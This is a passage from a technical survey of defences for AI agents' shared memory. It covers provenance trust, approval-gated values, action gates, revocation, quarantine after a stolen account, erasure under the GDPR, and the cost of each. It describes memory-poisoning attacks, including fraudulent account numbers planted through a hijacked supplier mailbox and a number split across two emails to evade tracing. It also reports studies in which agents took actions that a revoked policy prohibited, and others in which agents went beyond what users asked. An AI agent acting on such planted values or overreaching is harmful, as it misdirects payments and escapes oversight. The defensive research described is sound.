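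The weights are a weak point. A second model can estimate them, but its estimates may fall as text passes through more summaries. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link's weight is 30% lower than the one before, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the software ignores that link, finds no influential parent, and by default marks the record as trusted. Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids this problem but limits each summary's trust to that of the least trusted text in the model's input.

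This default partly explains why these results differ from Louck's, in which a lineage rule let through 78% of self-summarisation attacks. Louck assumed that a summary loses its link to the source, whereas Ouyang and Hou's software records the link automatically after a retrieval. Ouyang and Hou also offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on records without parent records. In their analysis, this setting would block even a reminder that a user had entered directly, unless the user confirmed it again.

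Xu and colleagues avoid the default by requiring positive evidence. They rank sources, from lowest to highest, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Reading requires at least an external source, navigating to a page requires at least user history, and risky actions require a user's confirmation. The gate finds the records that support each argument and applies the lowest rank among them, so an unrelated confirmation can't authorise a new account number.

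Their gate depends on retrieval as well as on labels. In 726 scenarios, the researchers added 20 irrelevant records to memory. No attack succeeded, but when the agent retrieved ten records, only 79.4% of legitimate actions went through. The record of the user's confirmation was often missing from those ten. When the agent retrieved 20 records, the rate was 99.0%. A company could avoid this problem by having the gate look up confirmations directly instead of searching by meaning.

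### Hiding text until someone approves a value

In all these designs, the model that plans the task can still read untrusted text. Jiang and colleagues remove that access in the single-user version of their system:

1. Software marks what the user types as trusted. It stores emails, web pages and all tool output as untrusted.
2. A protected model plans the task and calls tools but can't read untrusted records. When it needs something from them, it asks a second model, which can read them but has no tools.
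3. The second model finds a value, and the software gives the protected model only a handle, a placeholder such as "h3". An empty search also returns a handle, so the protected model can't learn anything from whether the search succeeded.
4. The protected model puts h3 into a tool call. The software looks up the value and shows the user exactly what it is, along with its source, the tool and the original request.
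5. If the user approves, the software runs the tool with that exact value and saves an approved copy. The original record stays untrusted.

The fifth step is endorsement, in which a trusted party approves an exact value from an untrusted source. An approver can also let the protected model read text without authorising the use of that text in any sensitive tool.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. Action Integrity means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or one the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs that start from the same trusted state and have the same typed input, random choices and timing, but different untrusted content. Let D be everything the software displays for approval together with the decisions, and B the protected model's behaviour. Then

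D₁ = D₂ ⇒ B₁ = B₂

Hidden text can therefore change what the protected model does only by changing what the approval screen shows or the decision about it. The proof goes step by step. If the protected model has received the same inputs so far, it chooses the same next operation, and only an approval can then give it different information. Jiang and colleagues checked both proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proofs don't cover whether an approval is wise, so both properties still hold if Alice approves a thief's account number.

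They tested the system on the Trojan Hippo benchmark, whose malicious emails stay inactive in memory until the user raises a sensitive topic, such as health or taxes. The test harness also tried to pass the attacker's address directly to the email tool, so an attack could succeed even if the protected model never attempted it. In the table, usefulness is the harmonic mean of scores on seven kinds of ordinary task, which is zero if the agent fails any one kind completely.

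| Model | Attack success, ordinary retrieval | Attack success, all values approved | Attack success, model decides | Usefulness, ordinary retrieval | Usefulness, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

For Kimi, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 10% even when the software approved every value, so much of the protection in this test came from parts of the system other than the approval decisions. The second model sometimes returned clean text or refused the attack, so the approver didn't always receive a harmful value. The zero success rates are also based on about 20 attacks per model, and nobody searched for attacks tailored to the approving model.

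The system replaced ordinary retrieval as well as adding approvals, so the gains in usefulness may come from the new search method. When a model made the approval decisions, it wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate values. Two smaller models wrongly rejected 8% to 32%.

An approval in this system can be reused because it covers a value and a tool but not the task, purpose, time or other arguments. If Alice approves an escrow account for one deposit, the payments agent may later send an ordinary invoice payment to the same account without asking. The design also trusts whatever its one user types. In the purchasing company, Bob could type any account number, so the software would have to check whether the person typing has authority over payment details.

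### Enforcement at retrieval

A company with many users also has to control which records reach an agent's input. The most reliable control is a separate store for each user. In tests by So and colleagues, it was the only control that eliminated exposure to other people's passwords, but it also prevents Alice's correction from reaching Bob. A shared store with an ownership filter can share some records and restrict others, but only if the memory service applies the filter to every request.

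When the payments agent searches on Bob's behalf, the service should take his identifier from the verified token. If the model supplies the identifier as a search term, a malicious record could cause it to supply Alice's instead. The service then limits the search to records that Bob may read before ranking them by meaning. If it filtered only the five closest records after ranking, all five might belong to other people, and Bob would get nothing even though the sixth was his. *AIM* enforces access in the search index itself.

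The same filter has to cover exports, requests that fetch a record by its number, and the background job that writes summaries. If that job can read every record, it can copy Alice's private note into a record that Bob is allowed to read.

Before a record enters the model's input, Ouyang and Hou's software checks its signature and its place in the log, and drops the record if either check fails. It then wraps the text in markers that give its trust level. The action gate reads these markers directly instead of relying on the model to report what it used. Zou and colleagues also mark retrieved memory as data that the agent must not treat as instructions. That could help against a stored command, but it doesn't address false data, such as a false account number.

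Filters alone don't determine what an agent should reveal when a record is relevant to several people. *GATEMEM* tested this with 91 long conversations and 2,218 hidden checks. It found consistent trade-offs between usefulness, access control and deleting information on request across the memory systems and models it tested.

### The action gate

Bob may be entitled to read the supplier's unconfirmed account number, so retrieval filters won't stop the payments agent from using it. Louck places a further check immediately before each consequential action. The gate works as follows:

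1. It reads the value that matters from the tool call, such as the account that will receive the money.
2. It looks for untrusted records that led the agent to this value. If it finds none, it allows the action.
3. If it finds some, it counts the independent trusted parties that support the value. With two or more, it allows the action.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a fresh approval from the user for this action. If there is one, the gate marks it as used and allows the action.
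5. In all other cases, it refuses.

The approval covers the tool, the value and the amount, and includes a time and a random number that prevents reuse. If Alice approves a payment of $8,400 to one account, the payments agent can't change the account or the amount after she approves it, and it can't use the approval twice. Her approval of a deposit to an escrow account would therefore not cover next month's invoice. The drawback is more requests for approval. Louck's rule is also written for an agent with one user, so the company has to add a check that the approver is allowed to change payment details.

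In tests with eight models, attackers wrote records that were openly malicious, disguised or specially adapted. These attacks succeeded in 31.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 4,032 runs with the gate. The adapted records contained false claims of confirmation, which the gate ignores. The agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks with or without the gate.

Louck then removed one part at a time. Without the stored origin, disguised attacks succeeded in 28% of runs and adapted ones in 22%, as often as with no defence. Without support from trusted parties, no attack got through, but the gate blocked some legitimate tasks. Removing the log of decisions affected neither attacks nor legitimate tasks, because the log helps people investigate but doesn't block anything.

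In the test with the memory product Mem0, the software kept the origins and the count of supporting parties outside the store, because Mem0 could have made two supporting records look like one when it merged records. The gate blocked every attack and allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The remaining action failed because of a formatting error that also occurred without the gate. The test included only two attack scenarios.

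A gate also fails if its components keep inconsistent records of what is trusted. Jiang and colleagues found this fault in the code supplied for another defence. The defence was meant to block outgoing email after the agent read anything untrusted. The email search tool recorded the untrusted reading in one component, but the sending tool checked another, which still listed the session as trusted. Four of 40 attacks on GLM-5 got past the defence.

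### Knowing which stored value the agent used

The second step of Louck's gate is the most fragile. Software can read the account number exactly from the tool call, but it can't observe which of ten retrieved records led the model to choose it. Louck matched text to find the responsible record in the 4,032-run test, and acknowledges that an attacker could disguise a value to avoid a match. For example, an attacker might split an account number across two emails. If the model joins the halves, the full number won't match any untrusted record, and the gate will allow the payment.

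In Louck's main comparison of defences, the software assigned each record's origin directly, so the comparison didn't rely on text matching. For real deployments, Louck proposes attaching an unforgeable token to each value and keeping it attached as software moves the value between tools, but leaves this to future work. Even then, if a model read the two halves and joined them in its own reasoning, the link to their origin would be lost.

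What a gate does when it can't trace a value therefore matters a great deal:

| Design | What a payment requires | If the software can't trace the account number |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Hou, default setting | No influential untrusted parent | Allows the payment |
| Louck | No untrusted record behind the value, or two vouchers, or a fresh approval | Allows the payment |
| Xu and colleagues | A recorded confirmation that matches the target | Refuses the payment |
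| Jiang and colleagues | A value the user typed or approved for this tool | Asks for approval |

For payments, the company can require that the account number exactly match either the registry's account field or an approval. The number assembled from two emails matches neither, so the gate blocks it without tracing its origin. This works less well for values that agents legitimately calculate. If the payments agent adds up three invoices, the total may not match any stored value, and the software then has to repeat the calculation or ask someone.

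### The supplier's account number from write to payment

Suppose first that the supplier really has changed banks.

1. On 3 March, the mail software verifies the email's signature and stores the original. The research agent writes its note, and the memory service adds the agent, Bob's identifier and the email as parent. The note may inform answers but may not trigger payments.
2. That night, a background job merges the note with Alice's payment terms. The software keeps the values apart, so the 30 days retain Alice's authority and the account number remains external.
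3. On 17 March, Bob asks the assistant to pay an invoice for $8,400. The memory service checks that he may read the supplier's record, verifies its signature and passes it to the payments agent.
4. The payments agent proposes to send $8,400 to the new account. The gate traces the number to the email and looks for support. The bank confirmation service matches the account to the supplier, but the registry still has the old number, so there is only one voucher.
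5. The gate sends Alice a prompt showing the payment tool, the account number and the amount. She calls the supplier on the number already on file and then approves. The gate marks her approval as used and the payment goes through.
6. A finance clerk enters the new account in the registry on the strength of that call. For the next invoice, the registry and the bank both support the number, and the gate doesn't need to ask Alice.

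Now suppose a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email's signature is valid, and the first three steps are the same. At the gate, the bank confirmation service reports that the account doesn't belong to the supplier, and the registry has a different number. Because neither vouches for the account, the gate asks Alice and shows her both results. She calls the supplier, learns that its account hasn't changed and rejects the payment. The payments agent can then propose the registry's account, which the gate allows.

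Ouyang and Hou's system can make that last correction automatically by replacing an untrusted value with a trusted one and trying again. It completed five of six banking tasks from AgentDojo this way, compared with four when the gate only refused. No attack succeeded under either rule. However, the test took its trusted values from the benchmark's answer key, and a company's registry can be out of date. Automatic replacement would stop the thief, but if the supplier really had changed banks, it would send the $8,400 to the old account.

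## Withdrawing trust from a user, agent or source

When Bob leaves the purchasing company, an administrator disables his login, and his agents' tokens expire within hours. Neither step changes the records he added to memory. Those records still have valid signatures, and the payments agent can still retrieve them and every summary that a model has built on them. In their survey of persistent agent state, Ding and colleagues call rollback, the ability to undo the effects of a bad record, the rarest capability.

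The company may also overlook some of the logins it has to disable. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic artificial intelligence* that the growing number of accounts for agents and services makes it hard to revoke privileges effectively.

### Departures and break-ins

When Bob's departure is planned, most of his records can stay in use. He was authorized when he wrote them, and his note that a supplier delivers on Tuesdays is as reliable as before. His personal preferences can expire. A standing instruction, such as one to reorder paper whenever stock runs low, needs a new owner.

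If a thief has used Bob's account, the company has to decide when his identity stopped being trustworthy, which is often before anyone discovered the theft. For example, if Bob reports a strange order on 20 March and the login history shows an unfamiliar device since 2 March, the company should doubt everything written under his identifier from 2 March on. If it isn't sure of the date, it should choose an earlier one, because it can restore a genuine record later but may not be able to recover a payment made because of a false one.

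Someone who steals a signing key can sign a new record and date it before the theft. The company should therefore rely on the time the memory service received each record, and check the service's log against a hash stored elsewhere to detect any alteration.

| Event | What to stop | Records in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bob leaves | His login and his agents' tokens | None, but standing instructions need a new owner |
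| A thief uses Bob's account | His login, open sessions and agents' tokens | Everything under his identifier since the break-in |
| A thief steals the research agent's key | That key and its certificate | Everything written with the key since the theft, for any user |
| A thief takes over a supplier's mailbox | Use of new email from that supplier | Everything based on the supplier's email since the takeover |

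In the mailbox case, the company has to search by source, because Bob and the research agent are both genuine and a search by author would find nothing wrong.

### Why marking a record is not enough

Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether this mark stops agents from using the fact. The revoked records in the study are policies that the organisation has replaced, such as a rule that one reviewer may approve a software release. The policies' authors are genuine, so the study doesn't cover stolen accounts, but a company that marks records written from a stolen account as invalid depends on the same mechanism.

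Researchers gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. An agent then asked an ordinary question, received the text of the retrieved records without their status, and chose between a safe action and one that the new policy prohibited. In one version, the researchers wrote both policies in each system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed it. In the other, they supplied plain text, and the system had to detect that one policy replaced the other.

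| System | Researchers wrote the records directly | System worked from plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy by default | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | Not possible through its interface | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but hid the status from applications |
| Mem0 | Withheld the revoked policy by default | Never recorded it |
| langmem | Deleted the old policy | Never recorded it |
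| cognee | Deleted the old policy | Never recorded it |

Shen and colleagues measured the consequences on Graphiti and on Mem0 with its default filter switched off. They ran ten trials on each system for every combination of nine scenarios and nine models. Both systems returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the prohibited action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

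The rate was zero when software removed marked records before the agent read anything. An instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the text did not show which policy was superseded. A filter on the agent's chosen action reduced the rate to 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the filter the revoked policies for comparison.

The 43.1% rate depends heavily on which scenarios were chosen. The rate was 81.0% in scenarios where the agent's instructions did not forbid the action and 12.9% where they did, though these groups also differed in other ways. Mem0 was safe with its default filter when the old policy carried a mark, so the main finding is that none of the five systems enforced revocation in both versions of the test.

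Filtering out the original record also fails once an agent has stored a conclusion based on it. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers saved each decision to take the prohibited action as a new record. Later agents then took that action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs, although the filter still removed the revoked policy. When the decisions instead went through Graphiti's normal process for adding information, it kept only 6.1% of them as active records, and the next agent took the prohibited action in 7.5% of runs.

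A second agent that uses the same store is a poor check on the first. After one agent had chosen the prohibited action, a reviewing agent with its own question made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs.

### Cleaning up after a stolen account

The company therefore has to withdraw the thief's records and everything derived from them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a method that takes all affected records out of use first and repairs them afterwards. Repairing without this first step took about half as long, but every affected record remained available to agents in the meantime. For Bob's account, the procedure could go as follows:

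1. An administrator ends Bob's sessions, cancels his agents' tokens and sets 2 March as the date from which his identity is in doubt.
2. The memory service finds every record written under his identifier since then, including those that agents wrote while working for him. There are 200.
3. The service follows the parent links from these records to everything built on them, then to anything built on that. It finds 60 summaries.
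4. It quarantines all 260 items. Investigators can still read them, but agents can't retrieve them or use them to justify an action.
5. For each summary, it disregards the 200 suspect records and checks whether the remaining parents still support the content. Fifteen summaries have enough other support, so a model rebuilds them from those parents.
6. The other 45 summaries stay in quarantine with the 200 records, which leaves 245 items out of use.
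7. Bob logs in again with a new password and reviews the 200 records. He recognises 150 as his own, and the service stores each of these as a new record with his fresh confirmation. Some of the 45 summaries may then have enough support to be worth rebuilding.

The service should rebuild the 15 surviving summaries rather than release the old text, because the thief's records may have influenced the wording. The support needed for a piece of information depends on how it will be used. One note from Alice may be enough for a delivery day, but an account number needs whatever the company normally requires before a payment. A note that Alice's assistant copied from one of the 200 records is a derived record, so it can't count as support.

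*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) tested this distinction between facts that lose their only support and facts that have other support. An agent made medication lists from hospital records, and the hospital's system then revoked a pharmacy record that belonged to a different patient. In 288 uses, the agent never listed a drug whose only support was the revoked record, but this is weak evidence because every method removed the revoked record or the facts derived from it before the agent answered. When a valid record also supported the drug, the agent kept it on the list for 18 or 19 of 20 patients, depending on the model and method.

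Chu also found that when records were short, having the agent reread the current sources for each task used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as any method that maintained a memory. If its store is small, the company could simply delete the quarantined summaries and have the assistant reread the remaining sources for each task.

Rebuilding often fails after a deletion. When Zhao and colleagues attempted every possible repair, they restored 24.6% of the candidates in one benchmark and 5.5% in another. After corrections, they restored 48.8% and 35.6%, because a correction supplies a replacement for the bad record. In Bob's case, 15 of 60 summaries is 25%, which is optimistic for a deletion.

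Payments based on a false record need separate treatment. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software follows links from records to actions as well as to other records. If an action can be reversed, the software logs that somebody must reverse it. Otherwise, it lists the action as irreversible. The software doesn't recover the money, so the finance team has to contact the bank.

### When parent links are missing

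This procedure can find a derived record only if some chain of links leads to it. Suppose a fraction p of links is missing at random, and a single chain of k links connects a derived record to the stolen account. The chance of finding the record is

(1 − p)^k

Each of the 60 summaries is one link away. If each used one suspect record and 5% of links were missing, about three summaries would stay in use. The loss grows quickly in longer chains. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and measured how many affected records remained available:

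| Links missing | Affected records still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

These results roughly match the formula with k = 19, which suggests that small gaps matter most where agents keep building new records on old ones. Six memory systems with no cascade procedure, including Mem0 and Zep, did worse, leaving 69.8% to 94.3% of affected records in use after a source changed.

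If the company knows that links are missing, it can search the whole store for account numbers and other exact values from the 200 records, but this won't find paraphrases. A safer approach is to quarantine every summary a model has written since 2 March and rebuild the useful ones from original records that aren't in doubt. The company would temporarily lose many harmless summaries, but it wouldn't have to know which ones the thief had influenced. A summary with no recorded parents should count as suspect, whatever its date, unless someone can establish where it came from.

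### Deleting a person's data from a permanent history

Quarantine keeps withdrawn records for investigators, but the person the records are about may want them erased. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Bob can ask the company to erase his personal data, with exceptions such as payment records that the law requires the company to keep. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, expects agent memory to be separated by user and purpose, to have strict retention periods, and to support erasure.

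A permanent signed log makes erasure difficult, because removing Bob's entries from its hash chain would look like tampering. Blockchains, which are hash chains that many parties hold copies of, pose a similar problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines state that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR. If nobody planned for deletion, an organisation may have to delete the whole chain.

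Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain run by and for a single organisation. But the EDPB adds that its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data, and they suit a company's own log too. It advises keeping personal data outside the chain and storing only a proof that the data existed. The purchasing company could divide each record like this:

| Part of the record | Where the company keeps it | What happens on erasure |
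|---|---|---|
| Bob's name and his pseudonym, "user 7f3a" | Separate identity table | Delete the row |
| Text of the record | Ordinary storage, encrypted | Delete the text and its key |
| Pseudonym, time and keyed hash of the text | Permanent log | Keep them, but delete the hash's secret key |
| Signature | Permanent log | Keep it |

The signature must cover the pseudonym and the hash, not the name and the text, so that it remains valid after the deletion. The log can still be used to verify that nobody has altered the other entries.

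The hash needs a secret key because an ordinary hash can reveal short texts. If a record contains only a five-digit door code, anyone with the hash can hash all 100,000 possible codes and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The EDPB considers that hashing without a key or a long random addition is generally not enough for personal data on a public blockchain.

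A pseudonym doesn't make data anonymous. The EDPB treats an identifier as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify the person. Deleting the row in the identity table may prevent this, depending on what other information remains. In a company of 40 people, colleagues may still recognise the one user who placed an order every Monday.

The company also needs the identity table to find all of Bob's records after a break-in, so it should finish any such search before deleting his row.

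Encryption helps with copies that the company can't easily overwrite, such as backups, because deleting the key makes every copy unreadable at once. But the EDPB still counts encrypted personal data as personal data, and points out that the protection ends if someone copied the key before it was deleted or breaks the encryption later.

### Deleting what a model wrote about someone

Deleting a user's messages leaves their data in summaries made from those messages. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original was no better than doing nothing at removing the copy in the summary. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, deleting it, and replacing it with a redaction marker all worked.

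Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, use encryption to reach these copies without searching for them. In their system, LinEra, the key of each derived record depends on the keys of all its parents:

key(summary) = H(key(parent 1), …, key(parent n), secret of its own)

The function H computes a summary's key from inputs that include the key of each message the summary is built on. Nobody can compute H without every input. If the company destroys one message's key, it can no longer compute the key of any summary built on that message, or of anything built on those summaries. Old backups of the message and everything built on it become unreadable too.

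The researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations and then asked for them to be deleted. After ordinary deletion, an attacker who later obtained every file and all the current keys recovered the secret or its topic in 70 cases. Giving each record an independent key only reduced this to 67, because the summaries stayed readable. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none. The researchers also found that Mem0's delete function copied the deleted text into a history file.

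LinEra treats everything the model read as a parent of what it wrote, so deleting a message also destroys summaries that merely had it in their input. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a summary that draws on f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. Deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of derived records when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. In both cases, rebuilding the lost records from the surviving messages restored the quality of the agent's answers.

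Key deletion can't erase copies made before the request, or the same fact in a message that nobody asked to delete. Other users can also lose access to shared data. If a summary combines notes by Alice and Bob, erasing Bob's note makes the summary unreadable for Alice too, until a model rebuilds it from her notes.

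## What authentication costs

Cleaning up after a stolen account is expensive, but a company pays for it only when something goes wrong. In ordinary use, authentication takes computing power and people's time, blocks some legitimate work, requires set-up and upkeep, and reduces privacy. Of these burdens, computing is the easiest to measure and by far the smallest.

### Computing time and storage

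Ouyang and Hou timed each step of their system on one processor core, using Ed25519, a common signature method. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a design that protects agents with signatures and fixed rules, reports similar times for another common method, which takes 102 microseconds (millionths of a second) to sign and 89 to check. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who delegated a task to whom, reports the time to check a whole delegation chain. The table compares these times with those of a language model that judges safety.

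| Step | Microseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an action may go ahead | 1.3 | Louck |
| Sign one record | 27.5 | Ouyang and Hou |
| Check one signature | 81 | Ouyang and Hou |
| Complete a signed write | 214 | Ouyang and Hou |
| Check and label eight retrieved records | 718 | Ouyang and Hou |
| Check a chain of ten delegations | Under 2,000 | *HDP* |
| Have a model check a prompt | 150,000 to 500,000 | *Authenticated Workflows* |
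| Have a model judge a record | About 2,000,000 | Louck |

Even the slowest cryptographic step here is at least 75 times as fast as the quickest check by a model. Network calls add more delay than the cryptography does. *Authenticated Workflows* puts network delays at 50 to 500 milliseconds, so when a payment needs the bank's confirmation, nearly all the checking time is spent waiting for the bank.

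Busy systems can sign many records at once. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole batch. It then signs that hash. With batches of 256, *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reports that this takes 0.266 microseconds per record. But checking one record alone requires eight extra hashes, or 256 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. Records also stay unsigned until their batch is complete. A company that writes 2,000 records in an eight-hour day would wait about an hour for each batch to fill, so it should sign each record separately.

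An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes. In a test by Bhardwaj, a store of 10,000 records used about 1.4 KB per record, so a signature would add less than 5%. Other data about a record's origin can take more space. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that logs agents' tool calls so that tampering can be detected, full protection increased each log entry from 272 to 512 bytes.

Complete histories are larger still. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a prototype that stores a full signed snapshot each time a task passes from one security control to the next. A one-step history took up 8.1 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), a ten-step history 27.6 KiB and a 20-step history 49.4 KiB. By comparison, a ten-step delegation token in *HDP* takes up only 4 to 8 KB. A memory service can save most of this space by storing each token once and putting only its hash in the records that depend on it.

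### How often someone has to confirm

Under Louck's rule, the assistant must ask for approval when too few independent trusted parties support a value from outside. Louck tested legitimate actions supported by one to four such parties. Actions supported by two parties all went ahead without a prompt when the rule required two, but all needed confirmation when it required three. If the purchasing company can consult only the supplier registry and the bank, requiring three parties for large payments would mean asking Alice about every large payment that uses an outside value.

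The number of confirmations per day is roughly

c = A × u × (1 − v)

The number of consequential actions that depend on an outside value but lack enough vouchers is c = A × u × (1 − v), where A is the number of consequential actions, u is the share that depend on an outside value, and v is the share of those that have enough vouchers. If 30% of 60 actions depend on an outside value and a third of those have enough vouchers, c is 60 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 12.

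Other uses of memory need few confirmation prompts. Xu and colleagues ran 250 cases through their check in five groups of 50. Four groups covered recalling facts, continuing a saved workflow, reusing a preference and carrying out an action the user had already confirmed, and none of these cases required a new confirmation. Cases in the fifth group lacked the necessary evidence, and one confirmation per case was enough. The researchers chose the size of each group, so the test doesn't show how often evidence would be missing in practice.

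Users can also share the work. Jiang and colleagues simulated 120 users with 122 shared entries, two of them false. When users could rely on entries that enough others had endorsed, each needed an average of 2.36 fewer approvals, a 38% drop from about 6.2 to 3.8.

Raising the number of required endorsements from 3 to 14 added 0.64 approvals per user. If each honest reviewer catches 40% of false entries, the change lowers the upper bound on a false entry's chance of promotion from about 61% to about 1%, a 58-fold reduction. The size of this reduction depends on the weak starting requirement, since the attacker had two identities and needed only one careless approval from an honest user to reach three. The simulation counted only the approvals users needed to proceed, and nobody measured how long a real person would take over each one.

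### Whether people read what they approve

Confirmation works only if the person looks at what they are confirming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software experience supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

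People who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but 148 of the 245 unrequested actions they faced still went through, including 133 they had personally approved. The group that decided on every action blocked about 20 percentage points more but still let roughly 40% through. Writing rules didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

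These figures show that asking a person for approval is far from a guarantee, even over a single day. They don't prove that people approved without reading. Some may have found the extra actions useful, and none of the actions was a disguised attack.

When agents ask for approval more often, some people stop making the decisions themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. Some users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The analysis covered only problem reports, so these numbers don't show how common it is for users to let agents act without asking.

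*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A memory system therefore shouldn't treat a source as more reliable just because Alice has approved its values many times. The study also recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone and warn more strongly when it can't.

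*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent trusts. The reusable approvals in the system by Jiang and colleagues involve a similar trade-off, although each covers only one exact value and one tool. For account numbers, the purchasing company should leave out the "always allow" button. It should show the new number beside the registry's old one, along with the bank's answer and a warning that the payment may not be recoverable.

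### Legitimate work that the system blocks

A strict system also refuses honest requests when it has lost the evidence for them. Xu and colleagues deleted data about records' origins at random and then tried 97 legitimate actions that users had confirmed. No attack succeeded in any of these tests, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell:

| Missing data | Legitimate actions allowed |
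|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% of sources | 88.7% |
| 20% of sources | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations | 78.4% |
| 10% each of sources, confirmations and risk labels | 82.5% |

Each percentage point of missing data blocked about one percent of legitimate actions. The last row fits this pattern because an action needs both its source and its confirmation. If each is missing 10% of the time, both are present in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. A missing risk label does not block any more of these actions, because the system then applies its strictest rule, which confirmed actions already meet.

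Much of this loss is avoidable. Xu and colleagues recommend saving a record and its origin in a single operation, so that a crash can't leave one without the other. They also recommend rejecting summaries that don't identify their sources. If evidence is still missing, the system should ask for a new confirmation instead of just refusing.

Even correct labels can cost some work, as in the password tests, where agents completed slightly fewer tasks with owner-named notes than without memory.

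Cruder defences that block everything suspicious are easier to set up, but they lose much more useful work. Jiang and colleagues tested a rule that stops an agent from saving anything to memory after it has read untrusted material. With GPT-5.4 and ordinary retrieval, the rule reduced the average score on seven kinds of harmless task from 99 to 67, and the agent failed at least one kind completely. Their own system, which also searches memory differently, scored 83 with a model making the approval decisions.

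### Set-up and upkeep

Research papers report the processing time that authentication adds, in microseconds, more often than the staff time it takes. Staff at the purchasing company have to register each agent, give it its own credential, connect the memory to the login service and decide who may change which kinds of record. Programmers have to add the new fields, log what the model read before each write, and place a check before every consequential action. After that, staff have to remove the accounts of agents no longer in use and update the rules when people change jobs.

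Keys also need careful management. An early version of Ouyang and Hou's key registry let a second registration silently replace an existing key, and it had no separate procedure for changing a key. An attacker with partial control of the machine could have attached their own key to an existing identity, which would have made old records appear to come from the attacker. The registry now rejects duplicate registrations and handles key changes separately. Companies also have to keep old public keys for as long as they keep records signed with them.

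Records from before the change have no verified author, so under a strict rule, every payment that relied on them would stop on the first day. Confirming 10,000 old records would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each. The company can instead use old records to answer questions, and confirm only the account numbers of its current suppliers. With 150 suppliers, that would take 75 minutes, plus any phone calls.

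For sources without signatures, such as most suppliers' web pages, the company has to maintain a list of approved domains, trusted database fields and phone numbers. If a supplier changes its domain and nobody updates the list, the assistant will treat the supplier's genuine messages as coming from an unknown sender.

### Privacy and anonymous contributors

To find everything a thief wrote under Bob's name, the company has to store who told the assistant what, and when. A manager could use the same history to look up everything Bob has told the assistant, including a question about sick pay or a complaint about a colleague. Such a history can be detailed. For each record, Bhardwaj's system stores the agent that created it, how that agent connected, its trust score at the time and a dated list of every later change. That system keeps its data on the user's machine, but in a company's shared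 memory the employer would hold the history.

The company can reduce this exposure by showing readers a role, such as "finance employee, verified", and limiting access to the identity table, though a title like "head of finance" would still identify Alice. Requests to delete personal data also add work, some of which the company can avoid by storing less data.

Some people will contribute nothing if they have to give their names. An employee who suspects that a supplier is bribing a colleague may not want to say so under a verified login. Porcelli cites earlier work on Sybil attacks, according to which requests for sensitive information may scare users away. The number of contributors a shared memory would lose this way is unknown.

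Identity checks can also concentrate data in a few companies. According to Porcelli, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that check visitors' ages in US states that require such checks. It often requires visitors to submit a face photo and an identity document and to disclose which site they want to visit.

Pseudonymous credentials, such as Porcelli's anonymous tokens for guests, are a partial answer. A blind signature keeps even the issuer from tracing a token to a person:

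1. The person's browser picks a random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. An issuer checks the identity document and signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. A website checks the signature. The issuer can't recognise the number, even if the website shows it to them.

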